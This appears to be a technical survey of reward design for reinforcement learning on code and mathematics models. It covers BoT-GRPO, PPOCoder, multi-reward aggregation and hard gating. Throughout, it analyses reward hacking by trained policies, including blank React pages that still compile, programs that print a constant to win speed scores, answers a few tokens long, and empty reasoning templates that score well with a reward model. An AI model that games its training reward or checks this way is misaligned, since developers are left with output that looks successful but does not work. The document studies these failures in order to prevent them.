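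### How few rewards are enough for React code?

Judging requires a model call for every rollout, while compilers and linters use almost no compute. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of rewards that would prevent reward hacking. They did this while developing BoT-GRPO, a version of GRPO that assigns different rewards to different tokens.

BoT-GRPO starts with a reward for the whole program and subtracts a penalty near each flagged line:

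$$r_t = r_{global} + w \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d(t,\ell)}{4}\right)$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the negative score for flagged line $\ell$, $w$ is a weight and $d(t,\ell)$ is the distance in lines from token $t$. Tokens on the flagged line receive the full penalty, those one line away receive 75% of it, and those four lines away receive none. The penalties come from the compiler, ESLint and the code judge, which flags up to three of the worst lines. The method then pools tokens from all rollouts to compute a mean and standard deviation. It weights each token by one over the length of its rollout, so a long program counts no more than a short one.

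This speeds up learning. With Qwen2.5-3B, BoT-GRPO passed a compile rate of 80% by step 40, while ordinary GRPO needed about 90 steps. But more precise penalties can't correct a reward that leaves out the real goal, as in the run with only the compiler and linter, which produced blank pages. One of these pages should have been a crop rotation planner, but the model never closed two text attributes, and the compile check still accepted the program.

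The code judge was enough to remove this strategy. Adding the screenshot judge improved layout and legibility further but wasn't needed for stable training. Yang and colleagues recommend always using the compiler, the linter and the code judge, and adding the screenshot judge when appearance matters enough to justify the cost.

The experiment supports the need for a judge more strongly than the need for a compiler and linter. No run used the judge alone, so the compiler and linter might add little. The quality check also covered only appearance. Claude Opus 4.6, a different model from the one used in training, compared pairs of screenshots and chose the better page. Screenshots can show that a page is blank but not whether its buttons work. This recipe therefore prevents the blank-page exploit, but a policy could still produce attractive pages that don't function.

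### Pylint as the only reward

In the React experiment, static analysis without a judge led to useless programs. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where training on Pylint alone worked better than training on tests.

They used diffusion language models, which begin with a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The two models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, had already been through supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues trained them with a form of GRPO on problems that models rarely solve, and compared five rewards:

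- The format reward is 1 if the output contains any code that can be extracted.
- The syntax reward is 1 if that code parses.
- The Pylint reward is the Pylint score divided by ten, and it counts only if the code parses.
- The similarity reward compares the tokens and syntax tree with a reference solution.
- The test reward is the fraction of tests passed.

Their accuracy measure is unusually strict. The model writes three programs for each problem, and the problem counts as solved only if all three pass every test. If each program passes independently with probability 0.9, the problem counts as solved about 73% of the time. The results were:

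| Training reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

On HumanEval, DiffuCoder scored 13.2 points higher with the Pylint reward than with the test reward. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, the advantage was only 0.6 points. Scores on a third benchmark, MBPP, stayed between 57.7 and 62.5 for both models under all five rewards.

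Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the sparse test reward, which stayed near zero on these hard problems, while Pylint can still give failing programs different scores. Skipping the tests also reduced the time per rollout from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds.

That explanation is plausible, but the HumanEval gain is little evidence about the effect of Pylint itself, because the format reward, which any non-empty program satisfies, produced 11.3 of the 13.2 points. DiffuCoder may have already been near 65 before reinforcement learning, and training on tests may have made it worse. This can't be checked from the results, which include no score for the models before reinforcement learning. The format reward quickly approached its maximum and would have changed the policy very little after that, which is consistent with this possibility. But the syntax reward should have behaved the same way,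 and that run ended at 52.0.

Requiring all three attempts to succeed may also enlarge the gap. If every problem were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, scores of 67.1 and 53.9 would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 88% and 81%. But the attempts are likely to be similar because the model samples at a low temperature, so the real gap in single-attempt success is probably between 6 and 13 points. A reward could also raise the score just by making the model more consistent across attempts, even if its single-attempt success rate stayed the same.

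Another experiment suggests that the Pylint reward mainly substitutes for tests when tests give no signal. Ouyang and colleagues showed DiffuCoder part of the reference solution as a hint during training, but not during evaluation. With a random quarter of the tokens revealed, training on the test reward gave scores of 68.1 on HumanEval and 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, both higher than training on the Pylint reward without hints. The best LiveCodeBench score for the Pylint reward with hints was 16.5, so its advantage almost disappeared once the model could solve more of the training problems.

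The advantage did not carry over to Dream-Coder either. The Pylint reward gave it the highest HumanEval score by a small margin, but its LiveCodeBench score was only 4.0, about half of what it reached with the format, syntax or similarity reward. The syntax reward more than doubled Dream-Coder's LiveCodeBench score to 7.7, although it had halved DiffuCoder's to 7.3. All the runs used the same random seed, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of these differences.

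### Adding style scores to the test reward

Ouyang and colleagues then added the other rewards to the test reward. The LiveCodeBench scores moved in opposite directions for the two models:

| Combined reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Tests, format | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Tests, format, syntax | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, similarity | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, Pylint | 10.8 | 3.9 |
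| All five | 9.9 | 11.1 |

Every combination of rewards hurt DiffuCoder and helped Dream-Coder, though adding Pylint without similarity helped by only 0.3 points. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra rewards stabilise training when the test reward is too sparse for the model to learn from, and interfere when it is already informative. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered, and on medium-difficulty problems a combined reward produced the best LiveCodeBench score, 16.2. Some combinations made the programs longer without making them more accurate, which is consistent with padding, although Ouyang and colleagues don't identify it as the cause.

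During training, the format and syntax rewards rose quickly to near their maximum, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. The combined reward therefore went up with little improvement in correctness. Ouyang and colleagues call this reward dominance and argue that the easy components overwhelmed the test reward.

DiffuCoder scored 14.0 on LiveCodeBench after training on format alone and 14.9 after training on tests alone, but only 8.9 after training on both together. Dominance can't be the whole explanation for this drop. Once every program in a group earns the full format reward, that reward adds the same amount to each program's score, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The harm would have to come from early training, from the occasional group in which one program still fails the format check, or from chance.

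## Why adding scores creates new failures

Adding scores together can put a wrong program ahead of a correct one, even when the tests alone would rank the two properly. PPOCoder's formula did this earlier with a buggy near-copy of the reference solution and a correct program that took a different approach. With a closer copy, and again without the KL penalty, the gap widens to 0.2 points:

| Program | Test signal | Syntax-tree match | Data-flow match | Total |
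|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy that fails a test | −0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| Correct, but written differently | +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

These match scores are invented, but the earlier functions for adding up whole numbers produce an even wider gap. The version with the wrong operator gets 1.7 (−0.3 + 1 + 1), and the correct formula gets 1.13 (1 + 0.13 + 0).

Shojaee and colleagues trained with PPO, but the effect on an update is easiest to see with GRPO. In a group containing both programs from the table and two failed attempts that earn 0.3 each, the near-copy gets an advantage of +1.16 and the correct program gets +0.83. The update therefore reinforces both programs, but it reinforces the incorrect near-copy more strongly. After enough of these updates, a group might contain three near-copies and one correct program. Each near-copy then gets +0.58 and the correct program gets −1.73,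 although their rewards differ by only 0.2.

### A high score can make up for a failed test

Under PPOCoder's reward, a program that fails a test outranks a correct one if its match scores total more than 1.3 points higher. A program that crashes needs a match-score lead of more than 1.6 points to do the same. A program that doesn't compile starts 2 points behind, which is the most that the match scores can make up, so it can at best tie with a correct program.

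Much smaller differences in the match scores are enough when they apply to many programs. If the share of correct programs falls by ten percentage points and the new failures run without crashing, the average reward falls by 0.13. Raising each match score by 0.07 more than makes up for this. A policy could gain reward this way without writing a near-perfect copy.

There is no sign that PPOCoder's policy gave up correctness for similarity. On MBPP, it solved more problems with both match scores in its reward than without them. This may be partly because its base model, CodeT5, is weak. When almost every program fails, a similarity score mostly ranks failed programs against each other, and there is little correctness to lose. The same formula is probably riskier for a stronger model, which already solves many problems and so has more correctness to lose.

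### Different programs can get the same total

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call a rollout's list of separate scores its reward profile. They point out that a fixed weighted sum gives many profiles the same total. With yes-or-no scores for correctness, format and length, worth one point each, there are eight possible profiles but only four totals. A correct answer of acceptable length in the wrong format gets 2 points, and so does a wrong answer that follows the format and length rules.

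The same thing happens with PPOCoder's reward. If the near-copy's match scores drop from 0.95 to 0.85, its total is 1.4, the same as the correct program's, and GRPO would give both programs the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the algorithm adds the scores before normalising them, a rollout's own scores affect its advantage only through their total. The proof covers any group of at least three rollouts in which every score varies. The paper is about image captions, but the proof doesn't depend on what the scores measure.

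Any rule that turns several scores into one number will give some combinations of scores the same total. This does no harm if the developer values those combinations equally, but when a correct program and an incorrect one get the same total, the training update can't favour the correct one.

Adding scores can also mislead a developer who plots only the combined reward. A rise from 1.4 to 1.6 might mean that more programs are correct, or that fewer are correct but another score went up.

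### Easy scores can crowd out correct answers

A policy can learn to follow a format in a few training steps, and the same format then works for every prompt. Correctness usually improves more slowly because each problem needs its own solution. If the policy settles on well-formatted wrong answers first, correct answers become rare, and the policy can't learn correctness from a group of answers that are all wrong. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in.

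They show it in a diagnostic run on mathematics problems. A response could earn 1 point for a correct final answer, 1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags, and up to 1 for staying within a length limit. All three scores had equal weight. Within five training steps, the combined reward rose sharply while accuracy collapsed:

| | Step 35 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 1.445 | 1.973 |
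| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| Format and length together (by subtraction) | 1.187 | 1.883 |

Accuracy lost 0.17 points, but format and length gained 0.70. Wrong answers that satisfied both rules soon dominated the rollouts, and responses became much shorter.

Each group had eight rollouts. If all problems were equally hard, about 91% of groups would have contained a correct answer at step 35, but only about 53% at step 40. The real shares were probably lower because problems differ in difficulty.

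The length score gave the full point to any response of up to 2,800 tokens, then fell to zero at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped. Very short answers earned no extra length points, but they had an advantage because they always finished. A response that reached the limit before closing its tags lost both the format and length points, and probably had no final answer either.

Suppose quick guesses are right 9% of the time and serious attempts are right half the time if they finish. A guess earns 2.09 points on average and a finished attempt earns 2.5. If unfinished attempts earn nothing, serious attempts earn more on average only when at least 84% of them finish. Many did not finish on hard problems. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an average length score of 57% on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition.

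Yuan and colleagues trained two models on the equal-weight sum. These are their average scores on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, after | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

The stronger model's accuracy fell by a third, while the weaker model's nearly doubled. So adding the scores with equal weights can also improve accuracy, at least when it is low to begin with.

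The training algorithm mattered too. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same summed reward with PPO, its accuracy ended at 54.3%, close to where it began. But it also gained much less on format, reaching 53.5%, and its length score hardly changed. The model may have avoided the shortcut only because it changed less overall. These were single runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

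The problem also appeared in question answering with citations. On a set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. One response cited a document that contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but described a government department without naming him. On a second set of questions, both scores improved. Helpfulness, correctness and coherence grades from a single reward model also improved together when used as the rewards. Those grades are highly correlated, so the policy had little opportunity to raise one while lowering another.

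Yuan and colleagues leave code generation to future work, so their remedy of adjusting the weights during training is also untested on code. The closest parallel on code is the reward dominance that Ouyang and colleagues described in their diffusion models. Adding the easy rewards lowered accuracy in only one of those two models, so a gap between easy and hard rewards doesn't always do harm.

### Why GRPO can abandon the harder goal

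In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO can move a policy away from correctness even if the policy starts out favouring it. Their mathematical model has one prompt and two scores, a primary score and an auxiliary score, each either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions, which lead to these outcomes with the following probabilities:

| Action | Both scores | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
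|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Primary | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

For code, the auxiliary action could be writing something that runs fast whether or not it works, and the primary action could be trying to solve the problem. The compatibility of the two scores, $\eta$, is the chance that a response earns both. The primary success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that an attempt at the primary goal succeeds when it doesn't earn both scores.

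The theorem covers symmetric aggregation rules, which give the same result if the two scores swap places. A plain sum is one example. The rule must also give more for one score than for none, and never less for two than for one. Under any such rule $f$, the difference in expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{aux}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{pri}[f] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

Both actions earn both scores with probability $\eta$, so those cases don't affect the difference in expected reward. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary action always earns one score, while the primary action earns one only with probability $\rho$. Because the two scores are worth the same, the auxiliary action's expected reward is higher by the probability that the primary action earns nothing, multiplied by the value of one score.

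Even a small lead in combined reward is enough for training to favor the auxiliary action. If the combined reward is the average of the two scores, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the auxiliary action has an average reward of 0.55 and the primary action 0.505. But the auxiliary action satisfies the primary goal only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the primary action.

GRPO doesn't maximise expected reward directly, because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues therefore need a longer argument to show where training ends:

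1. If the other rollouts in the group stay the same, raising one rollout's reward never lowers its advantage.
2. Imagine that the auxiliary and primary actions share their luck, so that either both earn both scores or neither does. The auxiliary action's reward is then never lower than the primary action's, and sometimes it is higher. Its expected advantage is therefore higher too, whatever the current policy. The null action has the lowest expected advantage.
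3. The size of an action's expected update is its expected advantage multiplied by its current probability. A common primary action can therefore grow faster than a rare auxiliary one at first, while the null action is still pulling down the group average.
4. Training gradually eliminates the null action. Advantages always average zero across the policy's choices, so once only two actions remain, the better one has a positive expected advantage and the other a negative one. The auxiliary action is the better one, and its probability approaches 1.

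Li and colleagues calculated this effect for a policy that starts with a 45% chance of choosing the primary action, 5% for the auxiliary action and 50% for the null action. They used the same $\eta$ and $\rho$ as above and groups of eight. The primary action gained at first, but the auxiliary action then overtook it and reached 99% after 10,235 updates. If the true reward weights the primary score at 0.9 and the auxiliary score at 0.1, it rises early on and then falls to 0.19, as in over-optimisation. Always choosing the primary action would give a true reward of 0.83.

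The theorem also holds for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division isn't the cause. With Dr. GRPO, although the takeover still happened in the same calculation, it took 22,445 updates. If the primary action never fails ($\rho = 1$), the two actions earn the same expected reward, and the one that starts out more probable takes over.

### When this counts as reward hacking

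Whether the outcome is reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If only the primary score matters, choosing the auxiliary action is hacking for any $\rho$ above zero, and the loss in true reward is $(1-\eta)\rho$. If the developer values both, with weights $w_P$ and $w_A$ and $w_P > w_A$, the loss is

$$(1-\eta)(\rho\, w_P - w_A)$$

and the outcome is hacking only when $\rho\, w_P > w_A$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that requires $\rho$ to be above about 0.11. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it must be above 0.67. If serious attempts then succeed only half the time, the auxiliary action really is the better choice by the developer's own weights.

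The theorem simplifies training considerably. It covers a single prompt and only two yes-or-no scores, so it doesn't apply to PPOCoder's reward, even though that reward is a plain, symmetric sum. It follows the average update and leaves out random sampling, clipping and the KL penalty. It also describes where training ends up if it continues forever, and getting close to that point can take a very long time. With $\eta = 0.8$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a 1% starting chance of the auxiliary action, that action took about a million updates to take over.

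Two other simplifications matter more for code. The success rate $\rho$ is fixed, so the policy can't get better at the task. The policy also has no action for writing programs that are fast and usually correct. Suppose it had an action whose programs were always fast and were correct with probability $s$. Under the average of the two scores, this action would earn $0.5 + 0.5s$, while the auxiliary action earns $0.5 + 0.5\eta$, so it would earn more whenever $s$ was greater than $\eta$. A plain sum can therefore favour good programs, but the theorem doesn't cover whether the policy will find them.

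### Fast programs that solve nothing

Li and colleagues tested this on code with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They took competition-style problems from the DeepCoder dataset, added a large-input test to each, and kept those where a human solution needed at least 10 milliseconds of processor time on that input. This left 3,741 problems for training and 185 for evaluation. The primary score was 1 if a program passed every test. The auxiliary score was 1 if its running time stayed below a limit on every test.

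In one setting the limit was 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could meet. In the other it was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met on the evaluation problems. Training lasted 500 steps, without a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, and the percentage of programs that finished within 3 milliseconds in the 3-millisecond setting:

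| Training reward | 1.7B: solved, 60 ms | 1.7B: solved, 3 ms | 1.7B: instant exits | 4B: solved, 60 ms | 4B: solved, 3 ms | 4B: instant exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.6 | 64.1 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 29.7 |
| Tests only | 32.5 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 25.5 |
| Tests and speed, GRPO | 9.6 | 0.0 | 98.4 | 35.0 | 10.8 | 91.4 |
| Tests and speed, Dr. GRPO | 13.2 | 0.8 | 97.6 | 39.1 | 7.5 | 93.0 |
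| Tests and speed, normalised separately | 14.8 | 1.6 | 96.6 | 37.2 | 12.3 | 88.6 |

Every policy trained on both scores solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Sample programs from both settings print a constant without reading the input, like the `print(0)` program that exploits CodeRL's tiered reward. Li and colleagues' method, which counts the speed score only when the tests pass, produced results close to those from training on the tests alone.

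The collapse with the 3-millisecond limit is not surprising. A correct program and a program that exited at once each earned one score, so a serious attempt could at best tie. Serious attempts also sometimes failed, while exiting at once always worked. Checking whether any correct program could meet the limit would have caught this mistake before training. The smaller model also didn't have to discover the shortcut, since 64% of its programs already finished within 3 milliseconds before training. These runs therefore don't test the theorem's more surprising claim that the auxiliary action wins even when the policy rarely chooses it at first.

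The 60-millisecond limit is closer to something a developer might use, but the test harness made wrong programs look fast. It ran the large input last, and only for programs that had passed all the other tests. Suppose a correct program takes 20 milliseconds on the ordinary tests and 400 on the large input. It passes but is too slow, so it earns only the primary score. If a bug makes it fail an ordinary test, it never runs on the large input. Its longest time is then 20 milliseconds, so it earns the speed score instead. Under a plain sum, fixing the bug would not raise the total. Some of the collapse may therefore come from how the harness measured speed rather than from adding the scores.

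Whether the speed score helped the larger model also depends on what the developer wants. With the 60-millisecond limit, adding the speed score lowered the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved from 59.3% to 35.0%, but raised the share of its programs that were both correct and faster than the human solution from 16.4% to 20.1%. A developer who needed only fast, correct programs might prefer the model trained with the speed score, although 185 problems are too few to be sure of such a small difference. Qwen3-1.7B got worse on both measures, and its share of fast, correct programs fell from 10.3% to 4.3%.

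### The same collapse on mathematics

Li and colleagues ran more experiments on mathematics, where they could vary the auxiliary score more easily. In one, a response earned the auxiliary score if it was shorter than 200 tokens. Both Qwen models ended up writing answers of about nine tokens with no reasoning. For example, the smaller model gave 1 as the remainder of $46^{925}$ divided by 21, but the correct answer is 4. Given four attempts at each problem, the smaller model solved 13.8% of problems at least once and the larger one solved 22.0%. After training on correctness alone, they solved 48.1% and 63.4%.

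Short, correct solutions existed, so a better policy was possible, and Llama-3.1-8B came closer to it. With a limit of 128 tokens, it learned to reason briefly and stayed at least 55% accurate, though training on correctness alone gave 76.6%. Adding an easy score doesn't always reduce a policy to guessing.

Another auxiliary score rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Almost all the Qwen models' answers became negative, and the share of problems solved fell to 2.6% and 4.1% for the two models. When Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the models first learned to be brief and then to give negative answers. Accuracy on a single attempt fell below 2% for both models.

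The collapse can come late in training, so good early results don't rule it out. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, kept up with correctness-only training for most of its run under the negative-answer reward. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the model trained on correctness alone.

This kind of failure can also be hard to notice when the task is too difficult for the model. On one set of hard problems, Llama-3.2-3B reached 20.1% accuracy after training on correctness alone and 17.2% after training with a second score added. That small drop doesn't show that half of the answers from the model trained on both scores were at most about eight tokens long.

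### How this differs from a missing goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model in which resources are limited and the reward covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

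Similarly, Yao and colleagues trained a policy on database tasks with a reward based only on tests. Few of its programs passed the security check until the researchers added a security score to the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility in their set-up can be higher if the reward can refer to every attribute, or if the person can update the reward over time. But in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the reward covered every goal and gave correctness the same weight as speed, and correctness still fell. A developer who adds a score to cover a missing goal may therefore cause a different failure, because a reward can include every goal and still combine them badly.

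The two faults overlap. Li and colleagues argue that adding scores can cause hacking even when each score is meaningful. But a fast program that gives wrong answers is useless to most developers, so one could also blame the speed score for rewarding it. If the developer redefines the speed score so that programs that fail the tests get 0, the average of the two scores is 0 for a wrong program, 0.5 for a slow correct one and 1 for a fast correct one, which is the right order. Training on brevity alone can also produce nine-token answers, so that collapse isn't unique to combined rewards. Adding a correctness score doesn't necessarily prevent it.

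## Counting secondary scores only when the tests pass

Giving a failing program no credit for speed is an example of a hard gate, a rule that counts the auxiliary scores only if the program passes its tests. If $C$ is the test score and $S$ is the sum of the auxiliary scores, the gated reward is

$$R_{gate} = C + \mathbb{1}[\text{all tests pass}] \cdot S$$

where the middle factor is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A gate on PPOCoder's reward reverses the order of the two programs that scored 1.6 and 1.4. The near-copy fails a test, so it loses its match scores and gets −0.3. The correct program keeps its match scores and still gets 1.4. If the two other programs in their GRPO group also ran and failed a test, the correct program now gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

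A product of the scores also gives nothing to a failing program, as long as the correctness score is 0 for failure:

$$R_{prod} = R_{correct} \cdot R_1 \cdot R_2 \cdots R_K$$

But a product also gives nothing to a correct program that has a zero anywhere else. (It needs scores that are never negative, too. If failure scored −0.3, a failing program would lose more reward the closer it came to the reference.)

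Lexicographic order compares correctness first and uses the other scores only to break ties. Program $y$ ranks above $y'$ if

$$C(y) > C(y'), \quad \text{or} \quad C(y) = C(y') \ \text{and} \ S(y) > S(y')$$

A weighted sum $C + \varepsilon S$ produces this order if $\varepsilon$ is so small that the whole range of $S$ can't bridge the smallest gap between two levels of $C$. PPOCoder's smallest gap is 0.3 and its match scores range from 0 to 2, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.15. Here are the two programs again, together with the correct closed formula for adding up whole numbers:

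| Program | Plain sum | Hard gate | Product | Lexicographic, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy that fails a test | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Correct, but written differently | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Correct closed formula | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.01 |

The product can't distinguish the closed formula from a failure, because none of its data flow matches the reference.

The gate and the lexicographic order treat failing programs differently. When every program in a group fails a test, the gate gives them all −0.3 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The lexicographic reward still ranks them by similarity. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this tie-break has as strong an effect as a difference in correctness would. The policy therefore gets a training signal, but that signal can push it towards near-copies.

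All these comparisons concern single programs, while training maximises an average over many. Suppose one policy solves 60% of its problems, with match scores totalling 0.4 for each correct program, and another solves 50%, with a total of 1.0 for each. If all the failed programs run without crashing, the policies average 0.72 and 0.85 under the gated PPOCoder reward, so the less accurate one scores higher. A gate stops a wrong program from outranking a correct one, but a large bonus for correct programs can still give a higher average reward to a policy that solves fewer problems. With the match scores multiplied by 0.1, the averages are 0.50 and 0.40, and the more accurate policy scores higher.

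### Rewarding good reasoning in ReCode

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used a gate to reward the reasoning that a model writes before its program. They first called the method Posterior-GRPO. The reward is

$$R = R_{format} + R_{tests} + \mathbb{1}[R_{tests} = 1] \cdot R_{reasoning}$$

The first two terms are each 0 or 1, and the test score is all-or-nothing. A separate reward model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1.

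The training data for the reward model came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coder, which wrote reasoning for a problem and then produced better and worse versions of it. The worse versions contained a factual error, a logical gap or a muddled transition. The reward model learned to score the better text in each pair higher. On 219 pairs that people had checked, the 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 50% for guessing. Maximising a score this unreliable is risky without a safeguard.

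Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% across several coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after GRPO with only test and format rewards, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning score. This comparison supports rewarding reasoning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the 54.9% run had no reasoning score.

Fan and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the hard gate for 500 steps. One added the reasoning score to every program's reward, and the other multiplied it by the fraction of tests passed (a soft gate). Both did worse than the hard gate on LiveCodeBench, and plain addition did worst. The results are presented as learning curves without final scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Under plain addition, the reasoning score climbed to almost 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on the benchmark stagnated. With the hard gate, the reasoning score rose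 slowly and stayed moderate.

Simply adding the scores failed here, even though it could not rank a well-formatted wrong program above a well-formatted correct one. The wrong program can earn at most 2 points, one for format and one for reasoning, and the correct program earns at least 2. The harm probably came from the average reward, because a policy that learns to score highly with the reward model on every problem gains almost a full point per program without solving anything new.

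The gate also lets the policy keep learning from easy problems, because the gated score still separates programs by their reasoning when they all pass. In that case, the update depends entirely on the reward model, and GRPO magnifies tiny differences between its scores. The policy could still learn to write reasoning that merely looks good, though it would be rewarded for this only when its program passes.

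### A gate is only as strict as its condition

The most precise comparison comes from test writing, a task closely related to coding. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests that expose bugs. Given a problem and a faulty solution, the model must supply an input that makes the solution fail, along with the correct output for that input. It earns one point for exposing the bug and another for the correct output.

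A reward model also scores each step of the reasoning: the analysis of the bug, the design of the test and the prediction of the output. Gan and colleagues varied only the condition under which this score counts. The policy was again Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and joint success means that a test meets both requirements:

| When the reasoning score counts | Correct output | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
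| Never | 81.69% | 25.17% |
| Always | 78.26% | 23.34% |
| If the test meets either requirement | 80.32% | 24.03% |
| If the test meets both | 84.21% | 27.69% |

The reasoning score did slightly more harm than good without a gate, but helped with the strict gate. On the 437 evaluation tasks, the difference between 23.34% and 27.69% is 102 against 121 successful tests. The training settings list a single random seed, so some of that difference could be luck, but a failure the researchers found in the ungated run makes the gate a more convincing explanation. One response had all the required headings, but its whole analysis of the bug was "Logical flaw." and the other sections were empty. The reward model had been trained on meaningful reasoning, so its scores for empty templates were unreliable.

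The loose gate barely helped, probably because it was easy to pass. The easier a gate's condition is to meet, the closer the gated reward comes to a plain sum. Before training, the policy met at least one requirement on about 52% of the evaluation tasks and both on 11%. It could meet the easier requirement by choosing a simple input and working out the answer, without exposing any bug. Ouyang and colleagues' Pylint reward has a similarly easy condition, since it counts if the code parses.

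Gan and colleagues awarded the two main points independently, so a correct output for a useless input still earned 1. In their plain GRPO run, correct outputs rose from 39.8% to 81.7%, while exposed bugs rose from 22.9% to 37.3%. The easier score improved more, but both went up, so this wasn't the kind of collapse that Li and colleagues' failure theorem describes.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

In these systems, the researchers chose the gate's condition. Li and colleagues propose a way to choose it automatically, as part of a method called Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). One score becomes the anchor, and the others count only if the anchor's condition holds:

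$$R_{TAG} = R_{anchor} \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The sums run over the auxiliary scores, and each $\lambda_k$ sets the size of that score's bonus. With one auxiliary score and $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a program gets 0 if it fails its tests, 0.5 if it passes but is slow, and 1 if it passes and is fast. Unlike a plain product, this rule still rewards a program that passes its tests but misses the auxiliary goal.

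To elect the anchor, Li and colleagues run a short training probe for each score:

1. Starting from the same model each time, they train on one score alone for 300 steps.
2. They generate responses to 256 held-out prompts with the resulting policy, and measure how much more probable each token is under that policy than under the starting model. The average log-ratio per token is the policy's drift.
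3. They choose the score with the smallest drift as the anchor, discard the probe policies, and start the real training from the original model.

The idea is that an easily exploited score pulls the policy towards behaviour the starting model almost never produced, such as printing the same constant for every problem, while a real task score should mostly strengthen behaviour the model already had.

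The measure of drift is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over responses from the trained policy. The forward divergence averages over responses from the starting model and can miss a new behaviour almost entirely. Suppose the trained policy uses a trick 5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The reverse divergence per response is about 0.49 if the starting model used the trick once in a million responses, and 0.84 if once in a billion. The forward divergence is 0.05 in both cases. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, using the forward divergence would have made brevity the anchor instead of correctness.

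With the reverse divergence, the method chose correctness in all eight main settings. The speed probes on code drifted 12 to 21 times as far as the correctness probes, and the auxiliary probes on mathematics drifted 3 to 23 times as far. Each probe needed about 7.5% as many rollouts as the main training run, judging by the batch sizes and step counts.

### What the guarantee covers

Li and colleagues prove that TAG reverses the outcome of their failure theorem if the anchor is the primary score. In the same simplified model, the primary action's expected reward is now higher than the auxiliary action's by

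$$\mathbb{E}_{pri}[R_{TAG}] - \mathbb{E}_{aux}[R_{TAG}] = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\rho}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\eta$ is again the chance of earning both scores and $\rho$ is the chance that a serious attempt succeeds otherwise. In the earlier example, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, averaging the scores gave the auxiliary action 0.55 and the primary action 0.505. Under TAG with $\lambda = 1$, they get 0.1 and 0.505.

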